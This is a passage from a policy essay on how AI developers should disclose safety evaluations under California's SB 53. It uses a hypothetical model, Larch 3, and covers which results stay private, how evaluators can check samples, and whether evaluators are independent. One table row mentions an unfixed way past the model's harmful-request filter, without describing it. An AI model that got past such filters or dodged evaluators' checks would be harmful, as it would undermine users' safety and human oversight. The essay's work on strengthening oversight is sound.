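| The model averaged 49% with the public scaffold and 52% with the private one; experts averaged 44% | Public | The scores contain no instructions |
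| All 300 answers from the public scaffold, with transcripts | Attested | Some of the correct answers would help an attacker |
| The released model's filter missed 1.5% of harmful test requests | Public | The case for release depends on it |
| A way past the filter that testers found last week | Private | It still works, so as few people as possible should know it |
| The threshold was 44%, set before the test; one of five reviewers opposed release; staff had nine days with the results | Public | It may be embarrassing, but it isn't dangerous |

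Most of the lines are public, though the withheld ones would fill far more pages. The evaluator doesn't have to read every transcript and can check a random sample instead. If a tool had failed in 15 of the 300 transcripts, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of those failures about 94% of the time. If it had failed in only three, the chance would be about 42%. The evaluator should therefore publish its sample size, so readers can judge how likely it was to miss a rare failure.

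Its attestation might report that six of the 60 questions had wrong answer keys, that nobody scored on them, and that removing them raises the model's average from 49% to 54% and the experts' from 44% to 49%. It might add that the full scenario was too dangerous to publish, but the developer could safely have named the four steps tested. An outsider couldn't have learned any of this from the public lines, and none of it would help an attacker.

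The assessment is trustworthy because a reader can now follow the argument and disagree with it. Larch 3 did better than experts on the steps tested, so the case for release depends entirely on safeguards, which have at least one unfixed weakness. A reader could fairly conclude that the developer should have waited.

The private lines still limit how far readers can trust the assessment. If the method for getting past the filter is very serious, "one open weakness" is too vague a description, and the developer should add a severity rating. It should also show the method to a government specialist, even if it doesn't want an ordinary evaluator to see it.

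### Who would check the checkers?

SB 53 requires none of this. In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count how much detail developers include in their frameworks among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They see the law as a way to produce evidence for better rules.

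That purpose suggests that a disclosure has enough detail if an official could use it to write a better rule. The public lines about Larch 3 would meet that standard. "We tested for biological risk and the model stayed below our threshold" would not, because an official couldn't tell from it whether the threshold or the test was any good.

Verifying is the harder half of "trust but verify", because few people can do the work and many of them move between the developers and those who check the developers' work. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined the California office that receives developers' confidential summaries. These moves are not evidence that the report was biased. But a state that wants independent evaluators will probably have to pay for some of its own and restrict how soon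 they can work for a company they have reviewed.

In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside the leading developers. These evaluators can learn about tests that never appear in any report, unlike evaluators who receive only a finished document. They would also have more to leak, and they might find it harder to criticize their colleagues after working with them for a year.

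Lawmakers could limit both problems by rotating inside evaluators and giving them the right to publish a short statement that the company can't veto. A sentence such as "The company ran eleven biology tests, and its report covers nine" would give attackers and competitors nothing useful, but readers would know to ask about the other two.
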